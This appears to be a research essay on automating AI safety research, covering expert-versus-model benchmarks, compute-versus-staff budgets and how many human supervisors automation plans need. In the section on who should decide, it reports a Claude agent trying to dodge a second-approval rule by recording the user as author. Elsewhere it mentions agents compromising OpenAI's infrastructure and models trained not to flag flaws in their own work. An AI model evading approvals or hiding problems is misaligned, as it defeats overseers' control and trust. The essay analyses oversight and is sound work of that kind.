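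Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each one to read up for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

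Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The quality of the models' results improved much more slowly. Their final scores, relative to the experts', doubled about every 15 months without accelerating. Both trends can be true because progress on a task usually slows towards the end. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few points, a slightly better model can reach the same score in half the time. That would help a team that is short of chips, but it doesn't make the model's results twice as good.

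The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A safety team that worked as the model did could easily adopt a method whose apparent benefit was due to chance.

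Originality made less difference than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, most of which combined published methods without changing them much.

The models had the advantage of a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and how they calculated it on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts had seen their own scores. Still, safety researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, so the lower figure is probably closer to their situation.

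Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether models could propose better next steps than human researchers. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 when the researcher began a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

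A model doesn't have to be very good to beat a decision that turned out badly, because almost any alternative will often be better. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for the April model, more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be detours for the model to win half of all comparisons.

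The test is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they choose better than researchers. The models can be compared with each other because they all faced the same 129 moments. A researcher who knew which suggestions to accept would gain a great deal, but the judge had hindsight, which a researcher in the middle of a project doesn't have.

For projects with a clear score, agents can already choose experiments about as well as experts, and much more cheaply. Neither test measured how well experts do with a model's help, so neither shows whether experts have become more valuable. In Anthropic's August experiment on alignment failures, human ideas did not measurably improve on what agents achieved alone.

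### Choosing the problem

*TasteVal* gave its participants the problems to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested the choice of question separately from the design of the study, in political economy. It compared the models' proposals with the published work of the political scientist Jim Snyder. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's study designs beat Snyder's in 93% of blind comparisons, compared with 9% for GPT-4's.

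The models did much worse at choosing questions. None of OpenAI's models beat Snyder even half the time, and only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat him. GPT-6.2 Astra chose worse questions than some less capable models, so a model can get better at designing studies without getting better at choosing what to study. But Snyder is a demanding standard, and a model that loses to him may still choose better questions than most political scientists.

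In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran the closest test of AI judgment in safety research. They had Claude write proposals for safety experiments and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt confident. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

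Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than guessing, including some that are among the best at other work. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned little before answering, so models may improve by thinking for longer.

The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the clearest cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Sometimes one had misread a proposal, but they also disagreed about whether a technique would work. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. They might agree more often with more time. An employer who asks one experienced researcher which of two projects to fund could easily get the opposite answer from another.

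Models might close the gap if they had enough human judgments to learn from. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists, mostly in fields far from AI, rate ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with these ratings, but a small open model trained on the ratings agreed with the scientists about as well as human peer reviewers do.

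That would be harder in a field as small as safety research. The trained model would also learn the researchers' prejudices. Evans found that scientists favour ideas similar to their own, and a model with the same preferences would be of little use to a field that might be neglecting an important risk.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. It compares more than 90,000 proposals, which models generated from the literature up to 2025, with the work that researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but differed greatly in their concrete approaches. This shows that models don't predict what researchers will do, but some of the models' choices may have been better than the researchers'.

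The best models are still worse than experienced safety researchers at choosing problems, though the evidence for a large human advantage is weak. It would take years to find out which of two projects was the better choice, and usually nobody finds out because only one of them goes ahead.

### Making a vague worry precise

Africa thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research is formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. One such worry is "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only because it expects this to serve some other goal. Before anyone can test for it, somebody has to define it precisely enough that a test would detect it and not something else. Companies also hope that each model will help align its successor, but somebody has to define "align" in enough detail to write the procedure down.

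In March 2026, Africa predicted that AI would help mainly by suggesting definitions for people to choose from. He expected this to make formalisation perhaps twice as fast, and expected no larger change for 18 months. He also predicted that execution would be almost fully automated within a year, which would make good research direction much more valuable.

The study of deceptive reports shows why it is hard to delegate the choice of a definition. The team has to decide whether a report is deceptive if everything in it is true but it leaves out a failed test. An agent could argue well for either answer, but the right one depends on what the team was worried about, and team members may discover that only by looking at cases and noticing which ones bother them.

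Africa acknowledges that his evidence is limited. It comes mostly from conversations with people at AI companies and from his own team's experience, and he knew of no good benchmark for formalisation. He also allows that taste might just be reasoning and search, in which case better reasoning could automate it suddenly.

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimates how much AI might speed up a partly conceptual project. The researcher first expected that 6 to 12 months of better tools would make the work three to five times as fast as a year earlier, but two months later lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments took longer, measurements were harder to interpret, and more of the work was thinking about which variants made sense. This is one person's forecast, and today's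 agents can work alone for much longer than the ones the researcher had in mind. But the reasons for the lower estimate probably still apply to projects that depend on slow experiments and unclear measurements.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was accelerating its engineering much more than its research judgment. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model focused on the wrong measures of success, and choosing what to measure is part of formalising a problem. In biology, Anthropic found that the model usually extended the user's framing and sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had already noticed. This is a problem for safety research, because a team's first definition is often wrong and somebody has to challenge it.

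Anthropic's research has sped up since June. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If scarce human judgment were already holding the company back, progress should have begun to level off. But the benchmarks behind METR's estimate favour well-specified tasks, where judgment matters least. Globaia adds that most of the speedup came from AI helping researchers, and that AI still couldn't make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

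### What the mathematical proofs show

AI's progress in mathematics is the best reason to doubt that research judgment will stay scarce. AI has been solving famous open problems at what Hall and Myers call a remarkable rate. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

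To find a proof like that, a mathematician has to sense which approaches are promising and when to abandon one, rather than try every possibility. AI now does this at least as well as people on some very hard problems, and it got there sooner than Africa expected. He had guessed that well-specified mathematical and theoretical work would be automated 6 to 12 months later than comparable experimental work. AI's earlier progress is a reason to give his 18-month forecast for formalisation less weight.

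However, people had already formalised the problem. Subhash Khot stated the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 and later won one of the highest prizes in computer science, largely for posing it. By the time an AI system took it up, two decades of research had shown why it mattered, and a proof checker could confirm the answer.

A safety researcher has no precisely stated conjecture to start from. "This model will not deceive its users" can't be proved until somebody defines deception, and a proof based on the wrong definition would be useless even if a proof checker accepted every step.

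The proofs show that AI can exercise judgment within a well-posed problem, even when the solution requires a new idea, but they don't show whether it can pose the problem. If AI systems began to state conjectures that mathematicians found as fruitful as Khot's, that would be much stronger evidence that they could do formalisation in safety research too.

### Deciding which risks matter

A field also has to decide how to divide its effort between risks, such as models that manipulate people and models that help someone build a biological weapon. Africa suspects that AI will take over these strategic judgments last, because they combine technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge. His main evidence is that nobody has claimed to have automated them, not even people who predict that AI will automate experimental research.

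Nobody seems to have tested models against people on such judgments, and it is hard to see how a fair test would work. A forecast about an unprecedented catastrophe may take decades to confirm, and successful precautions would make a correct warning look mistaken. Human experts have no record of success either, so the belief that they make these judgments better than AI is an assumption, though a reasonable one while models still tend to accept the framing they receive.

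Strategic judgment might also matter less than Africa thinks. He notes that Carlsmith considers it possible to argue for a system's safety from several independent lines of evidence. If so, researchers could reach a conclusion by collecting ordinary experimental results, but someone would still have to judge whether the lines of evidence were independent.

### Who should decide

Even if AI made all these decisions better than people, there could be good reasons to leave some to people. When a company releases a dangerous model, a court or a parliament can question the person who approved it, and the company can dismiss that person. They can't hold a model to account in the same way. A model may also have a stake in the decision if it is assessing its own successor or a copy of itself.

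By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude's code was roughly as good as its engineers'. Yet in one case it described that month, its rules required two approvals for a change because an agent had written it, where a person's change would have needed only one. Claude tried to avoid the second approval by recording the user as the author, following a note it had saved for itself, but a permission check stopped it. Requiring extra approval for agents makes sense even if their code is no worse on average, because they may try to get around the rules.

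However, accountability doesn't create many jobs. A company may need only one person to approve a release, whether ten studies support it or a thousand. But that person needs to understand the evidence, or the approval is a formality. An organisation that takes this seriously has to employ people who can explain and question the evidence, and these are the same people it needs for checking.

### What happens to research leads

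If agents take over only the choice of experiments, research leads lose part of their work. In the 40-hour project, leads spent 20 hours on judgment and checking. If agents reliably do eight of those hours and also make execution eight times faster, a project needs 12 hours from a lead and 2.5 from an implementer. With a budget for ten people, the team can complete 27.6 projects a week and needs 8.3 leads, slightly fewer than the 8.9 it needed when agents sped up only execution. But if the funder wants only the original ten projects, the number of leads falls from five to three.

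Leads therefore keep their jobs only if there are enough further problems worth studying and somebody pays for the work. The skills that make a good lead would also change. Leads who are mainly good at designing clever experiments would lose much of their advantage over an agent, while those who can tell that the team is measuring the wrong thing could use that skill on many more projects.

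## When is compute a better buy than another researcher?

A safety team with more good questions than it can study can spend money on people, model use and chips for experiments. People often call the last two "compute", but a team buys them separately. When an agent writes the training script for the deception study, the agent runs on an AI company's chips, and the team pays for the text that the model reads and writes. The training itself runs on chips that the team rents or owns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two separately in its economic model, because chips for experiments could strongly complement research labour, while chips that run AI models can replace it. A team can easily have too much of one and too little of the other, for example if its agents plan eight comparison models a day but its cluster can train only two.

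A team should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of useful research. If spending $10,000 more on chips would give the team two more useful experiments, and spending $10,000 less on salaries would mean one fewer, it should move the money from salaries to chips. The gain from chips then shrinks, because the team runs the most valuable experiments first, and it should stop when the gain equals the loss.

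Cheaper agents don't always deserve a bigger budget. If their price changes by a factor *p* while salaries stay the same, the best ratio of spending on agents to spending on people changes by the factor

*p*^(1 − σ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between agents and people. If the price halves and σ is 2, the ratio doubles. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.71, so the team uses more agents per researcher but spends a larger share of its money on researchers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which assumes an elasticity of 1 between compute and scientists, makes a similar point. If scientists are harder to replace than that, the best plan might invest more in them.

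### The price of an hour

In April 2026, Anthropic put the cost of its automated researchers at about $22 an hour, including model use and the training of the small models they studied. In August, Chen and colleagues reported roughly $4 an hour for model use alone, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The two agent figures aren't directly comparable, because the August figure leaves out each method's half-hour of training on an H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.

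Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, training 150 methods adds $225, for a total of about $1,200. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost about the same, so a whole search for a remedy cost about as much as one human idea that took the full eight hours.

Neither figure for agents includes the cost of the people who chose the problem, built the tests and looked for cheating. If two people had spent two weeks on this in April at $150 an hour, they would have cost $24,000, more than the $18,000 spent on the agents. The hourly rate for humans is probably too low as well, since an employer also pays for recruitment, management and office space. METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 comes to about $250 an hour for a 2,000-hour year.

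Checking an agent's work can cost far more than producing it. On these figures, an agent produces and trains one method for about $8, while two hours of a person's time to check it costs $300. Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for weak research taste by trying a very large number of ideas. Whether this is a good buy depends on how the results are checked. Suppose one in a hundred of the agents' ideas works, while an experienced researcher spends eight hours on each idea and one in five works. If a program can score the results, a success costs $800 with agents and about $6,000 with the researcher. If a person has to spend two hours checking every result, a success costs $30,800 with agents and $7,500 with the researcher.

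### What OpenAI's researchers use

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, twice the cost of eight hours of work at $150 an hour. The top tenth used about $23,000, a figure also reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, 2026). In mid-August, the median had been just over $600 and the 90th percentile just over $7,000. The median therefore quadrupled in about two months, which fits the monthly doubling reported in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson). Another year of monthly doubling would bring it to almost $10 million a day, so the growth has to slow soon.

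These figures also suggest a much higher hourly price than $4. If 10% of the researchers used $23,000 a day, another 40% used at least $2,400 and the rest used nothing, the average would be $3,260. OpenAI's agents ran for about 46 hours per researcher per day in October, so an hour of agent time cost at least $71 at list prices. A nonprofit that plans to use the best models on long tasks should budget more than $4 an hour.

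When OpenAI runs its own models, it gives up other uses of the chips, such as serving customers or training another model, rather than paying list prices. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

At October's list prices, adding $2,400 a day of agents to a researcher who costs $1,200 a day triples the total cost, so the agents would have to triple that person's output to be as good a buy as two more hires. In August, when the median agent cost was $600, an uplift of 1.5 would have been enough. The agents are easier to justify for a more expensive researcher. At $4,000 a day, an uplift of 1.6 would cover the October cost. The comparison assumes that the company can find two more people as good as the first.

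OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up to get frontier coding agents back if they lost them. The median answer was 40% of staff or 30% of compute. If 60% of the staff with agents get as much done as the full staff without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or 1.67. This is within the range that METR's respondents gave for the value of their work, and well below Anthropic staff's estimates.

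The respondents' answer about compute implies a lower uplift. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, so an uplift of 1.34 would make up for losing 30% of compute. Researchers who believed in an uplift of 1.67 should have been willing to give up 46%. Perhaps compute is scarcer at OpenAI than the formula assumes, or the respondents were guessing.

It makes sense that they guessed, since none of them had to make the trade. They also had to compare their present team with one they had never worked in, where nobody has agents and everyone has adjusted to working without them. METR's early trial showed that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. The question was also about losing agents altogether, whereas a budget decision depends on the value of adding a little more compute. Someone might give up 40% of the staff to keep agents and still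 gain nothing from running a fourth agent overnight.

### Can chips replace researchers?

Companies have had to choose between chips and staff for years, and their choices give some evidence of how well one replaces the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If a company responds by buying far more of it per employee, it is probably using chips in place of people. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ from

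ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. They found σ = 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

But an experiment in 2024 needed far more computing power than one in 2014, because the models were so much larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for them. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. That would make researchers and large experiments close to perfect complements, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

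The two estimates imply opposite changes in spending. If the price of chips halves while salaries stay the same, a company should triple its spending on chips relative to salaries at σ = 2.58, but halve that ratio at σ = 0.

The data aren't good enough to show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the result badly wrong. The first result depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they did it differently, σ fell to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers mild complements.

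For safety research, whether compute is a better buy than another researcher probably depends on the size of the models a team needs. A team that works with small models, as in Anthropic's August experiment, can often run a batch of cheap experiments instead of thinking harder about one. This is harder for a team that has to test its method on a commercial model, because each run is expensive. That team needs both the chips and someone who can decide which runs are worth paying for.

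### What safety organisations can afford

Few safety organisations could spend as much on agents as OpenAI does. At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, model use costs $600,000 a year per researcher. For ten researchers, that comes to $6 million a year, twice their combined pay at $150 an hour. Even spending at the August level would add $150,000 a year per researcher.

Resolution, formerly Sequent, has a $160 million grant and plans to do heavily automated safety research at scale. At $300,000 a year each, the grant could pay for about 530 years of researchers' work, close to what the field's 620 technical staff do in a year. If Resolution spent half on people and half on agents at April's $22 an hour, each researcher would have almost seven agents working alongside them during office hours. At $71 an hour, each would have about two. The price of agents and the choice of models therefore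 matter a great deal to any plan of this kind.

Smaller groups depend more on funders, some of which pay for computing. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has offered cloud computing alongside money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free API credits. Credits are worth less than cash to a group that is short of people. A group that would have spent $40,000 on model use and receives $100,000 in credits saves $40,000 that it can put towards a salary. It can spend the other $60,000 only on more model use, even if it badly needs someone to check the results.

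Credits from an AI company also make a group dependent on the company it studies. The company can change its prices, retire a model halfway through a study or block the harmful requests researchers need to test safeguards. METR's evaluators had free use of Claude at Anthropic. This may not have influenced their conclusions, but a group that couldn't operate without such help would have a reason to be careful about what it published.

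Studying open models, which anyone can download and run, removes part of this dependence. Anthropic says all projects in its fellowship programme use them. However, the agents in its experiments ran on commercial Claude models, so a nonprofit that wanted to avoid commercial models would also need agents built on open models, and chips to run them.

### Safety's share inside the companies

The AI companies have far more computing power than any nonprofit, so the amount they reserve for safety may matter more than all the grants combined. Anthropic gives safety roughly 6% of its research and development compute. That figure is hard to judge by itself because safety teams often work with small models, so they may run much more than 6% of the experiments. It also depends on whether the company counts work as safety when it makes a model both safer and more useful.

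AI companies employ many capable researchers but assign only a small minority to alignment. One pessimistic argument is that if AI systems become as capable as those researchers, companies will probably divide AI labour in the same way, because a competitor will still be only a few months behind. Plans that rely on AI to solve alignment would then fail because most of the AI labour would go into making models more capable.

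A constant share of AI labour may be enough for safety research to keep pace with capabilities research, depending on what else each needs. If AI labour grows tenfold and safety keeps 6% of it, safety gets ten times as much labour too. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, so with compute unchanged, ten times the labour makes capabilities research 3.5 times as fast. If safety research depends less on large experiments and its labour has a weight of 0.8, it becomes 6.3 times as fast and gains ground. But if safety research has to wait for people to check it, the weight on agents' labour might be only 0.3, in which case its pace would only double and it would fall behind.

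The share could also change, because AI labour is easier to move than human labour. A company would need more than a week to turn most of its engineers into alignment researchers, but it can reassign its AI agents in an afternoon and switch them back just as quickly.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some support to both sides. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments with its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements. Within a week of new security rules restricting where Astra could run, compute for reinforcement learning experiments fell by another 59% on Astra and rose by 17% on other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that compute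 subject to new controls will naturally shift to other research.

So a company can give safety the larger share of an important resource when an incident forces it to. Without such pressure, the argument's prediction seems right by default, because chips that one project can't use go to the next in the queue, which is usually a capabilities project. A company also earns money from a more capable model, while much of the benefit of safety research goes to people outside the company. Managers who follow the last-dollar rule and consider only profit will therefore spend less on safety than the public would want. Setting a fixed share for safety before the extra AI labour arrives would at least make any cut to that share visible.

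### A budget for ten people

Suppose a nonprofit has ten researchers, each of whom costs $300,000 a year and spends 1,800 hours on projects. Without agents, a project takes 40 hours of a researcher's time and $500 of chip time. With agents, it takes 22.5 hours, the same $500 of chip time and $600 of model use. The agents are a good buy because, for $600, they save 17.5 hours of a researcher's time, worth $2,625 at $150 an hour.

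To use agents on every project, the group needs $880,000 a year for models and chips and $3 million for staff, and it completes 800 projects. With only $440,000 for models and chips, it has to do more than half of its projects by hand and completes 565. A funder now offers another $300,000, which the group can spend on an eleventh researcher or on models and chips.

| Starting position | Projects a year now | With an eleventh researcher | With $300,000 more for models and chips |
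|---|---|---|---|
| $440,000 for models and chips | 565 | 598 | 725 |
| The same, but judging and checking agents' work takes 30 hours instead of 20 | 508 | 547 | 554 |
| $880,000 for models and chips | 800 | 833 | 800 |

For the group with too little compute, spending on models and chips adds almost five times as many projects as hiring another researcher. That advantage nearly disappears if agents' work takes ten hours longer to check, although the group would then have about $131,000 of the new money left over. For the group that already uses agents on everything, more compute adds no projects because nobody has time to direct more agents. That group should spend about $230,000 on a part-time researcher and the rest on that person's models and chips, which would bring its total to 862 projects.

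The table treats all projects as equally valuable. An eleventh researcher who noticed that the group was measuring the wrong thing could be worth more than 160 extra projects. The well-equipped group could use extra chips to repeat its most important experiments.

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher leaves. If the group with $440,000 for models and chips loses an average researcher and spends the salary on compute, its output rises from 565 projects to 692. The same change would reduce the output of the group with $880,000 from 800 projects to 720.

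## What human workforce do plans to automate alignment research assume?

A nonprofit that spends a salary on compute instead still expects people to direct every project, but some organisations want AI systems to do nearly all alignment research. Few of them have published how many people this would take, so most staffing figures are inferences from their statements about tasks, agents and budgets.

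### The Superalignment team

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed automating alignment research in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that people only had to build a system aligned enough, and good enough at research, to help align its more capable successors, rather than solve alignment for every future system themselves. One of his main reasons was that the field had more promising projects than researchers to carry them out, and automation would let an organisation turn computing power into research.

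OpenAI adopted the strategy in July 2023 and set up a Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a vast scale. The company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far to the problem and aimed to solve the core of it within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). It invited applications from excellent machine learning researchers and engineers, even if they had never worked on alignment.

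In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the Superalignment team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year and would probably not exceed 100 within the project's four years. The rest of the growth would come from "millions of virtual people". He expected AI to take over one type of task after another across the whole team, rather than replace employees one at a time, until it did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks.

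These figures aren't quite consistent. If people do 0.1% of the work, each can direct the work of 1,000 researchers, so a team of 100 would match 100,000. To match even one million researchers, AI would have to do 99.99% of the work. Each person would then have 10,000 virtual colleagues and, with six hours a day for supervision, could spend about two seconds a day on each.

Leike still expected to need people to keep track of what the AI was broadly trying to do, even after nobody could follow the details, and he thought this might take very different skills from those of his team. He also wanted auditors from outside OpenAI, because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. He gave no numbers for either group. His small team also depended on the people elsewhere at OpenAI who were working on aligning its existing models, and he estimated that there were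 more than a hundred of them.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One of them said that nobody had defined how to count the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year or almost everything in the final year.

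According to these sources, Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. A team that expects compute to do the work of researchers needs someone who can secure it, and needs that person before the automation works.

### What current plans state

OpenAI's current targets date from autumn 2025. The Information reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to reach the level of a research intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. Its "intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up. They also decide when to expand a system, halt work on it or release it.

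It is less clear which of these tasks people would keep after March 2028. OpenAI says its planned automated researcher will work "under human supervision" on both deep learning and alignment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and need less human input. Both may be accurate, but if the system chose the questions, its supervisors would mostly judge results and decide what to do about them. OpenAI has not said how many supervisors it expects to need.

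Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post on his personal blog, he described the goal as a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and that its members trust more than themselves. He expects people to understand a human-level automated researcher's work because it is in their own field. This implies that today's alignment researchers would be its first supervisors.

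Leike also reported that in an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If the smaller team with AI could match the output of the full team without it, the tools raised each person's output by 11–33%. The managers still needed most of their staff, but Claude was already doing most of the transcript reading, which is part of checking, and Leike estimated that decisions based on research taste took a very small part of his team's time.

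Anthropic's first automated researchers worked on weak-to-strong supervision. Leike (2026) explained that progress on it would let agents take on vaguer problems, where people can provide only weak supervision. People would therefore still supervise the agents, though he didn't say how many people this would require.

Resolution is much more specific about staff. It wants 40 to 80 full-time employees within two years, or 6–13% of the technical safety staff counted in September 2025, although Resolution's figure includes operations and security staff. A handful of research directors would have wide freedom over research and hiring. Resolution compares this to giving successful professors larger laboratories, which puts more work under the direction of people with good research taste. It also plans to test agents' work with both theory and experiments, so that a false result would have to pass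 two different checks.

Resolution is looking for experienced researchers and doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. This is almost the opposite of OpenAI's invitation to newcomers in 2023. A likely reason is that agents now do much of the engineering that strong newcomers could have done.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring success and compute needs. This suggests that the funder sees people as a limit on the work, too. Resolution expects to need more compute, more people or both later, so it isn't counting on automation to shrink its staff.

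Two of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the UK AI Security Institute's paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They evidently don't think its warnings about misleading safety assessments rule out automation, but they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

Carlsmith puts empirical research before conceptual research in the order of automation, but he gives no headcount. If automation follows that order, human experimenters would become dispensable sooner than people who can judge conceptual arguments. He says an organisation with a capable automated researcher could still fail for lack of staff, compute, money or attention from leaders. People would also have to do a lot of tedious work beforehand to adapt models to alignment research.

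Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told Transformer that there are no better options than automating safety research if AI progress speeds up. But he said that training gives models an incentive not to point out problems in their own work, because they would be penalised for it. Someone else therefore has to look for the problems, and he did not say how many people that would take.

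| Plan | Number of people | What people would do | After AI does most of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (2023) | About 20, unlikely to exceed 100 | The 0.1–1% of tasks AI can't do | People stay in the loop, perhaps with different skills |
| OpenAI's automated researcher (2028) | Not stated | Judge results and decide on release (inferred from their role today) | Human supervision, amount not stated |
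| Leike's goal at Anthropic | Not stated | Read and understand the automated researcher's work | Weak supervision of vaguer problems |
| Resolution | 40–80 within two years | Choose directions and catch errors | Not stated, but may need more people |
| Carlsmith's sequence | Not stated | Evaluate research and step in if needed | No meaningful role after hand-off, by definition |

None of these plans includes an agreed test for when supervisors could leave. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no consensus on what would be good enough. Few people are building such tests, and those who could are probably busy with alignment research. Researchers would also have to replace the tests regularly because, as Chen and colleagues note, existing benchmarks become too easy for more capable models.

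### How many supervisors?

Suppose an organisation's agents complete *N* agent-days of work every working day, where an agent-day is eight hours of running time. If each agent-day takes *c* hours to check and a supervisor can spend *h* hours a day on checking, the organisation needs

*P* = *F* + *Nc*/*h*

people. *F* is the number of staff whose work doesn't grow with the number of agents, such as those who set priorities or decide on a release. With six hours of checking a day, the number of supervisors, *Nc*/*h*, is as follows.

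| Time to check one agent-day | Agent-days per supervisor | Supervisors for 1,000 agent-days | Supervisors for 10,000 agent-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 | 333 | 3,333 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 83 | 833 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 14 | 139 |
| 30 seconds | 720 | 1.4 | 14 |

Some organisations will run out of money for agents before they run out of supervisors. With half its grant, Resolution could afford almost seven agents per researcher at $22 an hour, or two at $71 an hour. A researcher who spent six hours a day checking the agents' work would have only two hours left for everything else. Those six hours would allow 51 minutes per agent at the lower price and three hours per agent at the higher one.

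The supervision problem is far worse for a company with enough chips to run thousands of agents. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) considers 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Even 1,000 researchers who did nothing but read could cover only about one ten-thousandth of the output.

The same figures look less hopeless when converted into time. The agents run day and night, completing 30,000 agent-days every day. If each of the 1,000 researchers spends six hours a day checking this work, they can give each agent-day 12 minutes, long enough to read a 3,000-word report. Many managers spend less time than that reviewing an employee's day of work. But a manager usually has some reason to trust the employee's report, whereas here another AI system would have to write the report or confirm that it was accurate.

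The 12 minutes for checking each agent-day would also shrink. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If the number of agents grew at that rate and the staff stayed at 1,000, people would have about six seconds to check each agent-day after four years. The headcount can stay constant only if checking time per agent-day falls as fast as the number of agents rises. People may also cut that time without good reason, because, as Lermen points out, they tend to stop double-checking an automated system after its first few results turn out to be correct.

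AI reviewers could reduce checking time more safely. Suppose they read everything and refer 5% of agent-days to a person, who spends two hours on each. Human checking then averages six minutes per agent-day, and 1,000 agent-days need only 17 supervisors. But if one agent-day in 50 contains a serious mistake and the AI reviewers miss a tenth of these, two mistakes a day get through, or 20 a day with 10,000 agent-days. Adding supervisors to check the referred cases wouldn't catch any of them, so some people would have to examine a random sample of the work the AI reviewers had approved.

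### Can people supervise research they couldn't do?

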